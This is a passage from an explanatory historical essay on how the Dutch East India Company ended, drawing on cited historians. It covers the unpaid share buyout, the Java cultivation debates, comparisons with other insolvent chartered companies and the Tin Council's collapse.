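The financial papers contain share transfers for every year up to 1812, and the last ones in the old Amsterdam, Delft, Hoorn and Enkhuizen chambers date from 6 November 1812. Gaastra writes that the shares became worthless after 1796, which may well be true of their price. The transfers do not prove that anybody paid for the shares, because many could have been inheritances. Even in 1777, a normal year, inheritances made up 24 of the 150 transfers in the Amsterdam Chamber.

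The share transfers in 1812 make it very unlikely that the state had carried out the promised buyout, because if it had bought the shares after 1798, private owners would have had none left to transfer. The promise had also lost its constitutional protection in October 1801, when a new constitution replaced that of 1798.

On 24 August 1812 Napoleon decreed that shareholders could apply for new certificates for their shares. The administration recorded these certificates in a "liquidation register". Shareholders submitted 1,170 requests, more than 900 of them by mid-February 1813. The number and speed of the requests suggest that shareholders still had some hope of payment.

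The last request dates from 15 November 1813, when French rule in the Netherlands was collapsing. The administration went on recording certificates until July 1814. The share papers that Colenbrander describes are transfers, requests, certificates and receipts for certificates, and none is an account of money paid to shareholders. The buyout of 1798 was most likely never paid, although a later settlement is possible.

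### Was it a bankruptcy?

Dutch law recognised bankruptcy. Article 13 of the *Acte van staatsregeling* barred bankrupts and people whose estates had been declared insolvent from voting until they had satisfied their creditors, even if they had surrendered all their property. But, as Quinn and Roberds note, the law had no procedure for a body like the company, and the company's end differed from an ordinary bankruptcy in almost every respect.

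| | Ordinary bankruptcy | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Creditors or the debtor, usually through a court | The Holland assembly and the States General, by decree |
| Who takes control | A trustee acting for the creditors | A committee answerable to the National Assembly |
| What happens to the property | The trustee sells it | The state keeps the territory and most of the trade, and sells goods and some ships |
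| What creditors receive | A share of the proceeds, by rank | A promise that the state will pay all the debts |
| What shareholders receive | Anything left over, usually nothing | A promise of compensation |

After the takeover, a new trade office had to settle the old company's affairs, as in a liquidation, but it also kept the colonies' books and ran their trade. The administration recorded sales of Asian goods between 1796 and 1806, and the council put several ships up for auction in 1803 and 1804. The process had a different purpose from an ordinary liquidation, in which the trustee closes the business and uses its property to pay the creditors.

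The company had also defaulted in the ordinary sense, long before the takeover. It stopped repaying its anticipation money in 1781 or 1782, and by 1790 it was behind on ƒ81 million of its debt. "Bankruptcy" is therefore a fair word for its finances in the 1780s and 1790s, in the sense that it could not pay. But the word is misleading as a description of how the company lost power, because the creditors could never use their unpaid claims to seize the forts, dismiss the directors or sell Java.

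## What happened to the company's territories and the people it ruled?

Britain took over more than half of the company's territories in Asia from 1795 and kept some of them permanently. Java, where most of the company's subjects lived, stayed Dutch until 1811. The company's officials there kept their posts under the new republic and went on forcing farmers to hand over crops, so most people in the company's former possessions lived much as before long after the change of ownership.

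By the late eighteenth century the company ruled between 2.4 and 2.9 million people, about 2 million of them on Java. They had no vote on the constitution of 1798, which transferred the company's possessions to the Dutch nation.

### The Kew letters

William V reached England in January 1795. The British government reminded him of its 1788 agreement with the Dutch on defending each other's overseas territories. On 7 February he wrote to the officials in charge of the company's possessions and told them to admit British forces, to keep the possessions out of French hands. The British Library's *The British capture of Java, 1811* (2014) describes the authority he gave Britain as temporary.

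The officials had to decide whether to obey William's letters. He wrote as captain-general, the commander of the Republic's forces, and his family had held the company's highest office since the 1740s. But he had fled the country, and by the time the letters reached Asia, the new Dutch government was an ally of France. Officials who obeyed would be handing forts to Britain, their own government's enemy, but if they refused, they could expect a British attack and no help from the Dutch navy.

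The governors of Malacca, Ambon and West Sumatra let the British in without a fight, while Cochin, on India's south-west coast, surrendered after a short bombardment. Other governors refused the order, though the letters confused and demoralised many of them. The letters probably made the British takeover quicker and cheaper without changing the outcome, since Britain controlled the sea and posts that resisted usually fell too.

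| Possession | British takeover | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Cape of Good Hope | 1795 | Returned in 1803, taken again in 1806 and kept |
| Malabar coast, including Cochin | 1795 | Never returned |
| Malacca | 1795 | Returned in 1818, ceded to Britain in 1825 |
| Posts in Bengal, Coromandel and Surat | From 1795 | Returned after the Napoleonic Wars, given up around 1825 |
| Ceylon | 1796 | Never returned |
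| Padang, in West Sumatra | By 1800 | Returned after the Napoleonic Wars |
| Ambon and Ternate, in the Moluccas | Around 1800 or earlier | Returned after the peace of 1802, taken again in 1810, returned after the Napoleonic Wars |
| Java | 1811 | Returned in 1816 |

Ceylon was the most populous territory the Dutch permanently lost. Estimates of its population under Dutch rule in the late eighteenth century range from 350,000 to 817,000.

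Britain agreed in the Peace of Amiens in 1802 to return all the Dutch colonies except Ceylon, according to the *Directory and Chronicle 1903*, a reference book on Asia. War resumed in 1803, before the Dutch could take back everything they were owed. A second agreement, in August 1814, settled which colonies the Netherlands would recover after Napoleon's defeat, but the British stayed in Malacca until 1818.

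### On Java, the company's officials stayed

The government in Batavia did not follow the Kew letters and declared its loyalty to the Batavian Republic instead. It remained in charge of Java but opposed the new republic's ideas. The family of the Governor-General, Alting, had already weakened the commission sent to reform his administration, and he stayed in office until 1796. His successor, Pieter Gerardus van Overstraten, governed until 1801, when Alting's son-in-law Siberg took over.

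The constitution allowed the government in The Hague to choose new senior officials for the colonies, but for years it took its governors-general from the existing colonial government, according to an article in the Dutch magazine *De Tijdspiegel. Jaargang 50*. When Governor-General Siberg asked to be replaced, the ministry's naval and colonial section proposed an outsider, the reformer Dirk van Hogendorp, but a majority of the government rejected him.

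Supervision from The Hague was also slow. Day (1904), in *The Policy and Administration of the Dutch in Java*, notes that a letter sent in March 1800 had still not reached the Governor-General in January 1802. British warships were blocking the route, so a letter could now take longer to arrive than a letter and its reply once had.

The constitution of 1798 gave the officials in Batavia little reason to change anything. Article 231 of the *Acte van staatsregeling* kept relations between the colonies and the Netherlands as they were until parliament made new arrangements on a proposal from the Executive. Article 246 left the application of "republican principles" in the colonies to a later law, and Article 250 did the same for the internal government, police and courts of the Asian possessions.

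Under the constitution, each colony in the Americas and on the coast of Guinea was to receive a new constitutional charter, and its inhabitants were to regulate and pay for their own domestic administration. The articles on Asia contain no such promise. The constitution also guaranteed protection for the person and property of "every inhabitant" of the republic, but the eight departments into which it divided the republic's territory were all in the Netherlands, so the guarantee apparently did not extend to Java.

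On 23 April 1798 Dutch voters made the nation the owner of Java, but this did not change the position of anyone who lived there. Farmers who had owed coffee to the company now owed it to the republic, and the same officials collected it.

### How the company took crops from farmers

The main dispute about Java concerned these compulsory crops. The company received much of its produce as *contingents*, a tribute in goods, or as *forced deliveries*, which it bought at a price it set. It usually placed its demands with the *bupati*, the Javanese district rulers, rather than with farmers, and left the *bupati* to find the labour.

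Suppose the company wants 1,000 sacks of coffee from a district and offers half the market price. The bupati decides which villages must grow it, how many days they work and how much of the payment they receive. The company gets cheap coffee without employing tax collectors, but it depends on the bupati, so it has little reason to stop him from taking whatever else he wants from the villages.

H.W. Muntinghe, a Dutch official on Java who favoured reform, later explained why this system was hard to improve. A government that wants goods below the market price needs forced labour, which it can get only by upholding the power of the local rulers. In his view, such a government could not also protect people's freedom and property. The alternative was to let farmers grow and sell what they liked and to tax them.

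### Van Hogendorp's plan

Dirk van Hogendorp was the best-known advocate of the tax system. He had gone to Java in 1784, served the company there and in India, and risen to govern the island's eastern end. His attacks on the company's methods led to his arrest. He escaped to British India, returned to the Netherlands and published a report on the colonies at the end of 1799. The report caused a sensation, because the company had kept most facts about its rule secret.

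He argued that Javanese farmers had no reason to grow more than they needed, since others could take the surplus. He proposed giving them land as property or on hereditary lease and abolishing forced services. The government would tax land and persons, and compensate the bupati with a fixed salary and a rice allowance. He thought a tax of perhaps a tenth of the harvest would bring in more than the company's methods did.

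Van Hogendorp's best evidence came from Java. The company and local rulers had leased some districts to Chinese businessmen. Those who held small leases for tax collection often ruined the villages. But in parts of eastern Java, leaseholders who held large districts for a long time paid for labour, took a fixed share of the crop and let farmers pass their land on to their children. People moved in from the surrounding country, and these districts became the most densely populated and best farmed on the island.

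This is good evidence that Javanese farmers preferred fixed obligations and worked willingly under them, but weaker evidence for what would happen if all of Java adopted the system. The leased districts succeeded partly because people moved there from worse places, which could not happen everywhere at once.

The plan was also less liberal than it seemed. Van Hogendorp wanted to keep the spice monopoly and the restrictions on trade with China and Japan. His plan also kept some forced deliveries, which Day finds hard to reconcile with the rest of it.

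### The case for the old system

The government in The Hague asked three senior officials on Java, including Siberg, for their opinion of the plan. All three admitted that abuses existed but opposed the reform. They predicted that farmers would stop working if nobody forced them to, and might sell their new land and end up poorer.

That prediction had little support. The Chinese leaseholders already relied on free labour, and Director-General Wiese, one of the three officials, gave another example of it in the same report where he ridiculed the idea. The officials also had a personal reason to defend the system, because it gave them and their colleagues many chances to enrich themselves.

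Their practical objection was much stronger. Van Hogendorp's tax required a census and a land survey. Wiese asked who would allot some 400,000 plots across an area far larger than the Netherlands. The Dutch had few officials outside the main towns, so they would have had to leave the work to the bupati, the people whose power the plan was supposed to reduce.

Sebastiaan Cornelis Nederburgh, the former commissioner-general, led the defence of the old system in the Netherlands. In 1802 he published a treatise on whether to open the trade with Asia, and van Hogendorp answered it the same year. Nederburgh also feared revolution. According to an essay in the Dutch magazine *Onze Eeuw. Jaargang 9*, he took credit for suppressing a protest movement among Batavia's townspeople, which he saw as the start of an uprising. He told the king of Holland that he had saved Java from the fate of Saint-Domingue,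 the French colony (now Haiti) where enslaved people had overthrown their masters. He saw van Hogendorp as a Jacobin, a supporter of the most radical French revolutionaries. The label hardly fits, since van Hogendorp's plan kept the bupati in office and the spice monopoly in place.

The two men agreed about the purpose of a colony. Even Muntinghe wrote in 1813 that "every colony does or ought to exist for the benefit of the mother-country". The reformers believed that Java would earn more for the Netherlands if its people had a reason to work. They wanted the Javanese to be treated better, but mostly as a means to that end.

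### The commission of 1802–1803

On 11 November 1802 the government appointed a commission to settle the question. Its instructions, as van Rinsum quotes them, were to find the way of trading and governing that would do the most for prosperity, Dutch commerce and the country's finances. Van Hogendorp and Nederburgh were both members.

The commission reported on 31 August 1803, less than ten months later. It could work quickly because its members already knew the competing proposals, according to *Dutch Views and Uses of British Policy in India around 1800* (1988). The commission had seven members according to that article, but six according to Day. Nederburgh drafted both the report and a new colonial charter.

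| Subject | What the commission recommended |
|---|---|
| Coffee and pepper | Farmers must still deliver the whole crop to the government |
| Spices | The state keeps the monopoly |
| Sugar | Free trade |
| Most other trade | Open to all Dutch citizens, with some ports open to ships of friendly countries |
| Government of the Javanese | Local rulers and laws remain, under Dutch supervision |
| Colonial officials | An examination, fixed steps of promotion and salaries high enough to live on |
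| The council in The Hague | Bound by the charter and no longer free to send whatever orders it likes |

Merchants gained a good deal from this compromise, which would end the general monopoly of trade with Asia. The new salaries also gave officials less reason to trade illegally.

Javanese farmers gained much less. The commission wanted to improve their condition and abolish arbitrary taxes, but it also promised to uphold local laws and customs, which in practice meant upholding the authority of the bupati. It adopted Nederburgh's position against free cultivation, the question that mattered most to farmers. It argued that free cultivation would reduce output, require the government to pay many more officials, and leave the Dutch covering a deficit in Java.

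The victory had little immediate effect. The government adopted the charter in 1804, and a new colonial constitution of 1806 went further by freeing the cultivation of coffee and pepper. The government sent commissioners to Java to introduce the new system, but before they arrived, Napoleon's brother Louis became king of Holland and recalled them. Eight years after the nation had taken over the company's possessions, nobody had carried out a general reform on Java.

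### Daendels and the British

King Louis chose Herman Willem Daendels, a general with no colonial experience, as Governor-General. Daendels took office in January 1808 and changed more in three years than the commissioners-general had in six. He gave every official a fixed salary and forbade them to accept gifts. He replaced the province of Java's Northeast Coast with nine smaller districts. He also enlarged the army and began a great post road across the island.

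Daendels could reform whatever he liked because he received no dispatches from home for almost two years after his arrival. He later complained to Napoleon that the Dutch ministry had criminally abandoned the colony. The same weakness in the home government had helped earlier officials avoid reform.

His reforms strengthened the state but did not relieve the farmers. He had instructions to leave the contingents alone until he had reported on them, but Day finds that he extended the system. He also made heavy use of forced labour. The bupati became appointees of the colonial government, like civil servants, but received no salary. They lived on assigned rice fields and a share of taxes and coffee deliveries, so they still had a reason to demand more from the villages.

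The Javanese princes lost standing too. Under the company, Dutch representatives at the courts of Surakarta and Yogyakarta had given the princes precedence in ceremonies. Daendels insisted that his officials appear as their equals, which the princes resented.

Britain began planning an invasion before he left. According to the British Library account, Lord Minto, the British Governor-General of Bengal, sent Thomas Stamford Raffles to Malacca in October 1810 to prepare it in secret. Napoleon had annexed the Netherlands that summer, so Java was a French possession. The British landed in 1811, and the government of Java surrendered on 17 September.

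Minto then made Java a colony of the English East India Company, so the island's people were again ruled by a chartered trading company with its own army, eleven years after the Dutch company's charter ended.

Raffles, whom Minto appointed lieutenant governor, tried to do roughly what van Hogendorp had proposed. He introduced a land tax and tried to collect it through European officials, first from villages and later from individual farmers. Day concludes that the scheme collapsed because it was badly designed and too hard to administer. Raffles kept some of the forced crops, and many of the old abuses continued. His failure supports Wiese's objection that the government lacked the means to tax individual farmers, but not the claim that farmers would refuse to work.

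### From the return of the Dutch to independence

The Netherlands, now a kingdom under William I, the son of the last stadtholder, took Java back in 1816. The Dutch kept some of the forced crops and Raffles's land tax, but set the amount of the tax by bargaining with each village. From 1825 to 1830 they fought the Java War, a major revolt against their rule.

In 1830 the government returned to methods close to the company's. Under the cultivation system, villages had to grow export crops such as sugar, coffee and indigo for the state. The Netherlands needed money, and Day treats the system purely as a way to raise it. He links the system to famines and to people abandoning their homes. A new semi-official company, the Netherlands Trading Society, carried the crops to Europe and sold them at auction.

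The state had far more control over its officials than the States General had ever had over the company's. Yet public ownership did not lighten the demands on farmers, because the treasury now depended on the crops that had once paid for dividends. The Dutch parliament gained real influence over colonial policy only after 1848, and it dismantled most of the system around 1870. Forced coffee growing continued on a smaller scale into the twentieth century.

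Slavery also outlived the company. The colonial articles of the 1798 constitution do not mention it, and Daendels had orders to improve the condition of slaves but not to free them. The Dutch abolished slavery in the East Indies in 1860, sixty years after the company's last charter ended.

It is harder to judge whether ordinary people were better or worse off after the company had gone. Day thinks their condition had already improved in the late eighteenth century, because Java's population grew quickly once the wars there ended in 1755. He credits the company with this peace but admits that it had helped cause the wars. But a growing population does not show that people were well governed. By his own account, farmers constantly left the Dutch districts to escape the company's demands, and parts of eastern Java lost people towards the end of the century because the company kept taking men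 for military service.

Day also shared the colonial assumptions of his time. He judged the company by what he called the "low standard of primitive political organization", which the company could easily meet. The farmers' movements are better evidence, since they show what people on Java did when they had a choice.

Most of the other evidence comes from Dutch and British officials who were defending their own record or attacking somebody else's. Reports to the Netherlands also became much rarer after 1795 because of the British blockade. Knaap (2012), in *The Dutch Colonial Archival Legacy in an Age of Regime Change*, concludes that historians can learn what happened locally only from collections in Asia and South Africa, above all the Indonesian national archives in Jakarta. Until they use those collections, the takeover's effects on village life will remain less certain than its effects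 on the government.

The Dutch ruled the company's former territories in the archipelago until Japan occupied them during the Second World War. Indonesian nationalists declared independence in August 1945. The Netherlands fought to regain control but recognised the new state on 27 December 1949, almost exactly 150 years after the date usually given for the company's end.

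## Was it debt, war or revolution that ended the company?

Historians have blamed all three. A long decline left the company with little cash and a lot of short-term debt. The war of 1780 then made it insolvent, and the revolution of 1795 brought in a government that was willing to take it over. The revolution best explains why the company ended when it did, because other chartered companies of the period also ran out of money, and their fate depended mostly on whether the state wanted to replace them and had an alternative.

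### Was the company bound to fail?

The argument for a long decline starts with events well before the war. In 1741 Van Imhoff, the incoming Governor-General, wrote that the company's territory and trade had grown too large for it to manage alone. Nierstrasz argues that the company could not meet the demands of the eighteenth century. It cut back its activities in Asia and relied more on its employees' private fortunes instead of raising new capital in Europe. It gave employees privileges in the areas it left, so they gained power at its expense. This may help explain why officials in Batavia could so easily frustrate the reformers of the 1790s.

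Boxer also believes that efficiency and standards fell during the century. Nierstrasz sees British supremacy in Asia as the last step in a development that began in Bengal decades before the war of 1780. On this view, the war only exposed how weak the company had become. If Britain had not attacked that year, a later war would have had the same effect, because any long delay to the return fleets would have left the company unable to repay its short-term lenders.

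Earlier shocks support this argument. Gaastra reports that the company's share price fell from 572 to 250 per cent of face value in 1672, when France, England and their German allies attacked the Republic. The company sold more bonds to get through its financial problems in the following decades. In May 1737 a gale at the Cape sank seven ships of the return fleet, two more than the company lost at Saldanha Bay in 1781. When the news reached Amsterdam, the share price fell only from 620 to 580. In 1737 the company had only recently begun to rely on anticipation money, which by 1780 made any interruption far more dangerous.

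The comparison with 1672 is imperfect because the Republic had a much stronger navy then. But the losses in the storm of 1737 had nothing to do with the navy, and they suggest that the company could once lose a large part of a fleet without alarming its investors.

It is much harder to show that failure was certain. De Vries and Van der Woude's estimates imply that the company used up ƒ24 million of its capital between 1730 and 1780, or slightly less than ƒ0.5 million a year. By the main estimates, it still had between ƒ48 million and ƒ62 million left, enough to last at least another hundred years at that rate.

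The losses might have accelerated, but the signs just before the war were mixed. In 1779 the company was late in repaying the Exchange Bank. But J.J. Steur, the historian of the company's reform plans, regards 1775–1780 as a period of improvement, and the anticipation money was below its 1765 peak. De Vries and Van der Woude did not think the company's prospects in 1780 were hopeless, if it carried out one of the reform plans.

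### Could it have recovered without the war?

Steur concludes that the war was fatal. In 1780 the company's assets still exceeded its debts by a wide margin, and it had just had its two best decades of auction revenue. Britain then attacked for reasons unrelated to the company's finances, and within ten years the company was deeply insolvent, a decline unlike any it had suffered in peacetime.

Gaastra finds that a recent credit crisis had also done less harm to the VOC than to its main competitor, the English East India Company. The crisis hit banks in Edinburgh and London in 1772 and spread to Amsterdam, where the banking house of Clifford & Sons failed. Its head, Jan Clifford, had been a director of the VOC until his death that year. If the VOC had already been about to collapse, it would probably not have come through the crisis so well.

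The company could have recovered only if its directors had reformed it, however, and their record makes it doubtful that they would have. In 1772 the director Cornelis van der Oudermeulen submitted two memoranda that carefully analysed the company's income and costs. Thomas Hope attacked them fiercely, although he had sharply criticised the management in 1755, when he was only a shareholder. After the war, the Gentlemen Seventeen took until 1788 to write their own reform plan, and they wrote it in reply to a letter from William V. Since they acted so slowly in an emergency on that scale, they would hardly have acted faster in a comfortable peace.

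The timing of the debts also makes it harder to blame the war. By the higher estimate for 1780, the company's debt rose by about ƒ12 million during the war and by ƒ53 million in the six years after it, so about four fifths of the increase came in peacetime.

The war's effects on the company continued after 1784. The company had lost half its fleet, the peace treaty let British ships into its protected waters, and nobody would lend to it without a guarantee. These effects probably account for a good part of the later deficits. But the company's Asian posts had been losing money since long before the war, and it could only run such large deficits because the provinces guaranteed its loans. Without those guarantees, it would have had to stop sending out ships well before its debts reached ƒ91 million in 1790.

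If Britain had not attacked in 1780, the company would probably still have been solvent in 1795, because at its earlier rate, it would have lost only about ƒ7 million more by then.

Nierstrasz describes the next war with Britain as the final blow. The war made the company's position worse, since the British took many of its posts, but it does not explain why the directors lost their jobs, because the dates do not fit. Holland's new assembly issued its first decree on the company in June 1795, only four months after William V wrote to the colonial governors from Kew. News of what the governors in Asia had done could not have reached the Netherlands by then.

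### Would the old Republic have kept it going?

The old Republic had repeatedly rescued the company since 1782, and in January 1794 the Gentlemen Seventeen were still preparing for the next extension of their charter. Within two years a completely new government had taken power and its States General had dismissed them, though the company's debts had changed little.

Odegard's *Recapitalization or Reform?* (2019) indirectly supports this political explanation. It studies the Dutch West India Company, the VOC's counterpart in the Atlantic, which went bankrupt in 1674. Odegard argues that the Dutch chartered companies were too political to understand as businesses alone. He describes the VOC's end as a nationalization but does not claim that the revolution was its only cause.

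The new government's handling of the Atlantic colonies provides more direct evidence. By 1795 a public council already ran the former West India Company colonies, while two separate bodies managed Suriname and neighbouring Berbice. Holland's delegates proposed merging the three bodies to unify the administration, according to Telting's *Inventaris van het archief van het Comité tot de Zaken*, a guide to the records of the committee that replaced them. The States General agreed on 9 October, eleven weeks before they dismissed the VOC's directors. The council was already a public body, so they cannot have replaced it to rescue an insolvent company. The new rulers evidently wanted central control of the colonies for its own sake.

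This explanation's weak point is its assumption that the old Republic would have kept paying. By the end of 1793 the Republic's support was already faltering, and Holland's members of the State Committee were planning for the company's collapse.

The old Republic had already nationalized a chartered company. In 1791, the year Holland guaranteed several new loans to the VOC, the States General dissolved the West India Company and took over its possessions and debts. The old government therefore had no objection in principle to taking over a company, although the VOC's debts made it much more expensive to take over.

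Without the revolution, the VOC would probably have ended in a similar way, but more slowly and on better terms for the directors. A natural time for it to end would have been the close of 1796, when the last extension granted by the old Republic ran out.

Even if the company had been solvent, the revolutionaries would have had reason to remove its directors, most of whom owed their seats to the old political system. But Holland would not have had the legitimate interest in the company's affairs that came from guaranteeing its loans. The shareholders would also have been much harder to put off with a promise of compensation, since their shares had been worth about ƒ24 million in 1777. The debts made the takeover easier to justify and cheaper to carry out, though they had not been enough to cause one under the old government.

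### The West India Company's bankruptcy of 1674

The States General founded the West India Company in 1621 under a charter modelled largely on the VOC's. The company was supposed to profit from Atlantic trade and colonies while fighting Spain and Portugal. Odegard describes it as a self-financing organisation for overseas warfare, which makes its bankruptcy an especially useful comparison.

The Dutch West India Company started with ƒ7.1 million in capital and increased it to more than ƒ17 million by 1639, but it spent far more than it could afford on trying to conquer Brazil from Portugal. The provinces had promised to help pay for the war, but in 1668, fourteen years after the company lost its last strongholds there, they still owed it an estimated ƒ5–6 million. A contemporary writer put the company's total obligations at ƒ36 million in 1649. If that sum includes the share capital, the company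 owed about ƒ19 million, although Odegard notes that this is hard to reconcile with the claims that creditors later submitted.

Like the VOC, the West India Company kept operating for many years after it could no longer pay its debts. In the late 1650s its creditors agreed to wait for their money in return for 4 per cent interest. The charter was due to expire at the end of 1671, which forced the directors, shareholders and bondholders to negotiate. They quickly ruled out selling the company's property, because nobody could find a buyer for the overseas possessions and the proceeds would have covered little of the debt. The bondholders suggested leasing the gold trade to the VOC for ƒ150,000 a year, enough to pay for the forts in West Africa. In return they offered to buy ƒ1 million of the company's stock, but the directors refused.

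In September 1674 the States General dissolved the company and founded another with the same name and almost the same powers. The old shareholders and creditors received stock in the new company.

| Claim on the old company | New stock, as a share of the claim | Cash the holder had to pay, as a share of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 15% | 4% |
| Most loans made before 1656 | 30% | 8% |
| Loans made after 1656 | 100% | None |

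Those who had lent after 1656 did best because they had taken a risk on a company already in serious trouble. The others had to pay or lose their claims. For every ƒ1,000 they held, owners of old shares could pay ƒ40 for new stock with a face value of ƒ150, and owners of old bonds could pay ƒ80 for ƒ300. Either payment was worth making if the new stock would sell for more than about 27 per cent of its face value.

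These payments had raised only ƒ1.24 million by 1695, so the new company had far less money to work with than its predecessor. But bankruptcy changed very little for most people who worked for the company. As far as Odegard can tell, the new company sold none of the old company's ships and dismissed none of its staff, and the West African forts remained in use.

The West India Company's new charter also gave its creditors some power. A third of the directors came from the bondholders, a third from the shareholders and only a third from the old board. The VOC's creditors never got such a role. They probably had less bargaining power because the VOC could borrow under Holland's guarantee, whereas the West India Company needed new cash from its existing creditors.

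According to Odegard, nobody suggested in 1674 that the state should govern the colonies itself. He thinks this was because the central government was weak and the provinces would accept only an organisation in which their own interests were represented. The Dutch navy took several colonies in the Atlantic in the 1670s, including New Netherland, which it recaptured from the English. But the Republic had no other body that could govern and defend these colonies, and it soon lost nearly all of them. The States General needed a company in the Atlantic, even a bankrupt one.

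### Three other companies that ran out of money

When the States General dissolved the second West India Company in 1791, they put a temporary board in charge of its colonies. Telting records that a permanent Council of the Colonies began work on 13 November 1792. The Republic still had no strong central government, so that weakness cannot fully explain why nobody proposed a state takeover in 1674. The second company's smaller size may have made it easier to absorb.

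Britain made a different choice in 1773, when Parliament lent the English East India Company £1.4 million, roughly ƒ15 million, and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan. The company had asked the government for help because the previous year's credit crisis had left it unable to meet its obligations. The Regulating Act of the same year put a new Governor-General and council in charge of Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence on political and financial matters.

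The loan was smaller than the ƒ21 million that Holland gave the VOC in 1788, yet the English company survived as a ruling power for another 85 years. Unlike the VOC, it collected taxes from the large population of Bengal and had the Royal Navy to protect its ships. Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a major rebellion in India. By then the company had long since recovered from its cash crisis, and it lost power because of how it had governed.

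Britain captured the French East India Company's headquarters at Pondicherry during the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), and the company came out of the war heavily in debt. In 1769 the king suspended its monopoly and let private merchants trade with Asia. The Crown took over its property and debts the following year. The government returned to chartered trade in 1785, when it gave another company a monopoly.

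| Company | Debts | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch West India Company, 1674 | Perhaps ƒ19 million in 1649 | Creditors and shareholders receive stock, and most pay in new cash | A new company with almost the same powers |
| Second Dutch West India Company, 1791–92 | The state takes them over | The state also takes the possessions | A public council governs the colonies |
| English East India Company, 1772–73 | Needs a loan of £1.4 million | Limits on dividends and more public supervision | Keeps its governing powers until 1858 |
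| French East India Company, 1769–70 | Mainly from the Seven Years' War | The Crown takes its property and debts | Private merchants take over the trade |
| VOC, 1795–98 | Well over ƒ100 million | The nation takes its property and debts and promises to buy out shareholders | A public committee, then a council, governs what remains |

### When insolvency ended a company's rule

The comparison suggests that five conditions matter. The company must have outside creditors it cannot refuse, and a rival must be able to cut off its income. A superior authority must have legal power over the company and want to use that power. Finally, a successor must be able to carry the debts and run the territory.

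Creditors had little power by themselves. The West India Company's lenders waited almost twenty years and then accepted stock worth far less than most of them were owed. The VOC obtained a moratorium, so its lenders could not demand repayment. Creditors could refuse to lend more, but this lost most of its force when a government provided a loan or guarantee. The government then became the company's one large creditor, and the company could not refuse its demands.

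A rival that can stop a company's ships turns a temporary shortage of cash into a lasting loss. Such a rival is the clearest difference between the VOC and the English company. No enemy cut off the English company's income after 1773, so a single loan got it through the crisis. The VOC needed one loan after another because it had lost ships, posts and protected markets to the British.

The last two conditions can explain why the outcomes differed, but legal power over the company cannot, because all five governments in the table had it. In 1674 the States General wanted the West India Company to continue and had nothing to replace it with. In 1773 Parliament wanted to control the English company but left the work of governing to it. In the other three cases the state was ready to take over the company's property and debts, and each company lost its position.

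The VOC met the conditions at different times.

| Condition | When the VOC met it |
|---|---|
| Outside creditors it could not refuse | From December 1780 until the moratorium, and then under its dependence on Holland's guarantees |
| A rival able to cut off its income | 1781–1783, and again from 1795 |
| A superior authority with legal power over it | From its foundation in 1602 |
| Political will in that authority | To supervise it from 1790, and to remove its directors from 1795 |
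| A successor able to carry the debts and run the territory | Partly, from March 1796 |

Three of the five conditions held by 1781, but the company's directors stayed in charge for another fifteen years. For most of that time, the States General had the legal power to remove them but did not want to use it. All five conditions held only after the revolution.

Five cases are too few to turn this list into a general rule. Three of the companies were Dutch, and several companies suffered from the same wars and credit crises. The cases also weren't independent, since the Dutch government of 1795 could follow the example of 1791. The list was drawn from the same cases it is supposed to explain, so it naturally fits them. Every company had a higher authority over it, so the comparison offers no evidence about an insolvent governing body that has none.

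Political will is the hardest condition to measure. Inferring it from the fact that a government ended a company makes the explanation circular. For the VOC there is some independent evidence. Holland issued its decree in June 1795, six months before the States General dismissed the directors, and in October the States General reorganised the Atlantic colonies, where no company needed rescuing. There is equally good evidence that the will was missing in 1674, because the participants discussed many plans for the West India Company and none involved direct government by the state.

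The final condition is also a matter of degree, because a state can remove a company before it has a competent replacement. In the Atlantic, the committee that took over in November 1795 soon could not pay bills of exchange for the garrisons on St Eustatius and St Maarten. Telting reports that the National Assembly investigated and found the committee's management arbitrary and disorderly. The accountant-general had no proper books and could not set any up. Some committee members were merchants who let their own financial interests influence decisions. Parliament decided to abolish the committee from 1 April 1798, but it stayed in office until 29 December 1800 because no replacement was ready.

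## Have modern international bodies that earn their own income ended in insolvency?

At least one has, the International Tin Council, which bought and sold tin to steady its price. It ran out of money in October 1985 and never traded again. Few other bodies have ended this way, because most have some protection that the council lacked. Central banks can issue the money they owe, bodies funded by fees can often raise them, and bodies funded by members' dues usually cut spending until the members pay.

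The Tin Council resembled the VOC more closely than these other bodies. It had public powers, traded on its own account and borrowed against goods it had not yet sold. But governments supplied much of its capital, so it was only partly self-financing. It also had no territory or soldiers, so it had little to sustain it once its lenders stopped supporting it.

### How the Tin Council worked

Tin-producing and tin-consuming countries founded the council under a treaty that took effect in 1956, and five more treaties followed. It was based in London, near the London Metal Exchange. *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990), a legal history of the council's collapse, describes two ways it could keep the price between an agreed floor and ceiling. It could limit its producing members' exports, and it could trade from a buffer stock, buying tin when the price fell to the floor and selling when it rose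 to the ceiling. If the council judged the market well, this trading paid for itself.

The buffer stock had already run out of money once, in 1958. But the council had no bank debt then and still held a lot of tin, so it remained solvent.

The council's members later let it borrow. The House of Lords' 1989 judgment on who had to pay the council's debts, *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia*, quotes a borrowing clause from the second treaty, of 1960, although Mallory dates the power to 1965. Under that clause, consuming countries owed nothing on loans that the council secured with its tin. The sixth treaty, which took effect in 1982, dropped this protection and did not say who would pay outside creditors if the tin was worth too little to cover the debts.

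The sixth treaty also provided for a buffer stock of 50,000 tonnes. Members were to pay for 30,000 tonnes, and the council was to borrow to buy the other 20,000, using its tin and, if necessary, government guarantees as security. Members paid for only 20,000 tonnes. The United States and Bolivia, two important countries, had refused to join.

### Propping up the price on credit

In 1981 the world used only 85 per cent of the tin it produced. The council still raised its target prices late that year. To support them, it bought 51,665 tonnes of tin in 1982, more than a quarter of what the world used in a normal year.

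The high price encouraged producers outside the agreement to sell more. The council's members cut their exports by almost 40 per cent, while Brazil increased its exports by more than half in 1984. Smugglers in South-East Asia sold about as much as Brazil. The share of world production that the council controlled fell from 74 per cent in 1980 to 52 per cent by 1984.

The council borrowed from banks and pledged tin worth 125 per cent of its loans as security. If it bought 100 tonnes at £10,000 a tonne, for example, it could borrow £800,000 against them.

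| Price per tonne | Value of the tin | Loan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £1,000,000 | £800,000 | The bank has all the security it wants |
| £8,000 | £800,000 | £800,000 | The bank asks for another £200,000 in tin |
| £6,250 | £625,000 | £800,000 | The tin no longer covers the loan |

The council also bought tin for future delivery, which took tin off the market for less cash. These purchases raised the price, which made the tin the council already owned look more valuable and let it buy still more. Mallory calls this a "virtual pyramid scheme" that would probably have collapsed eventually unless the members put in more money.

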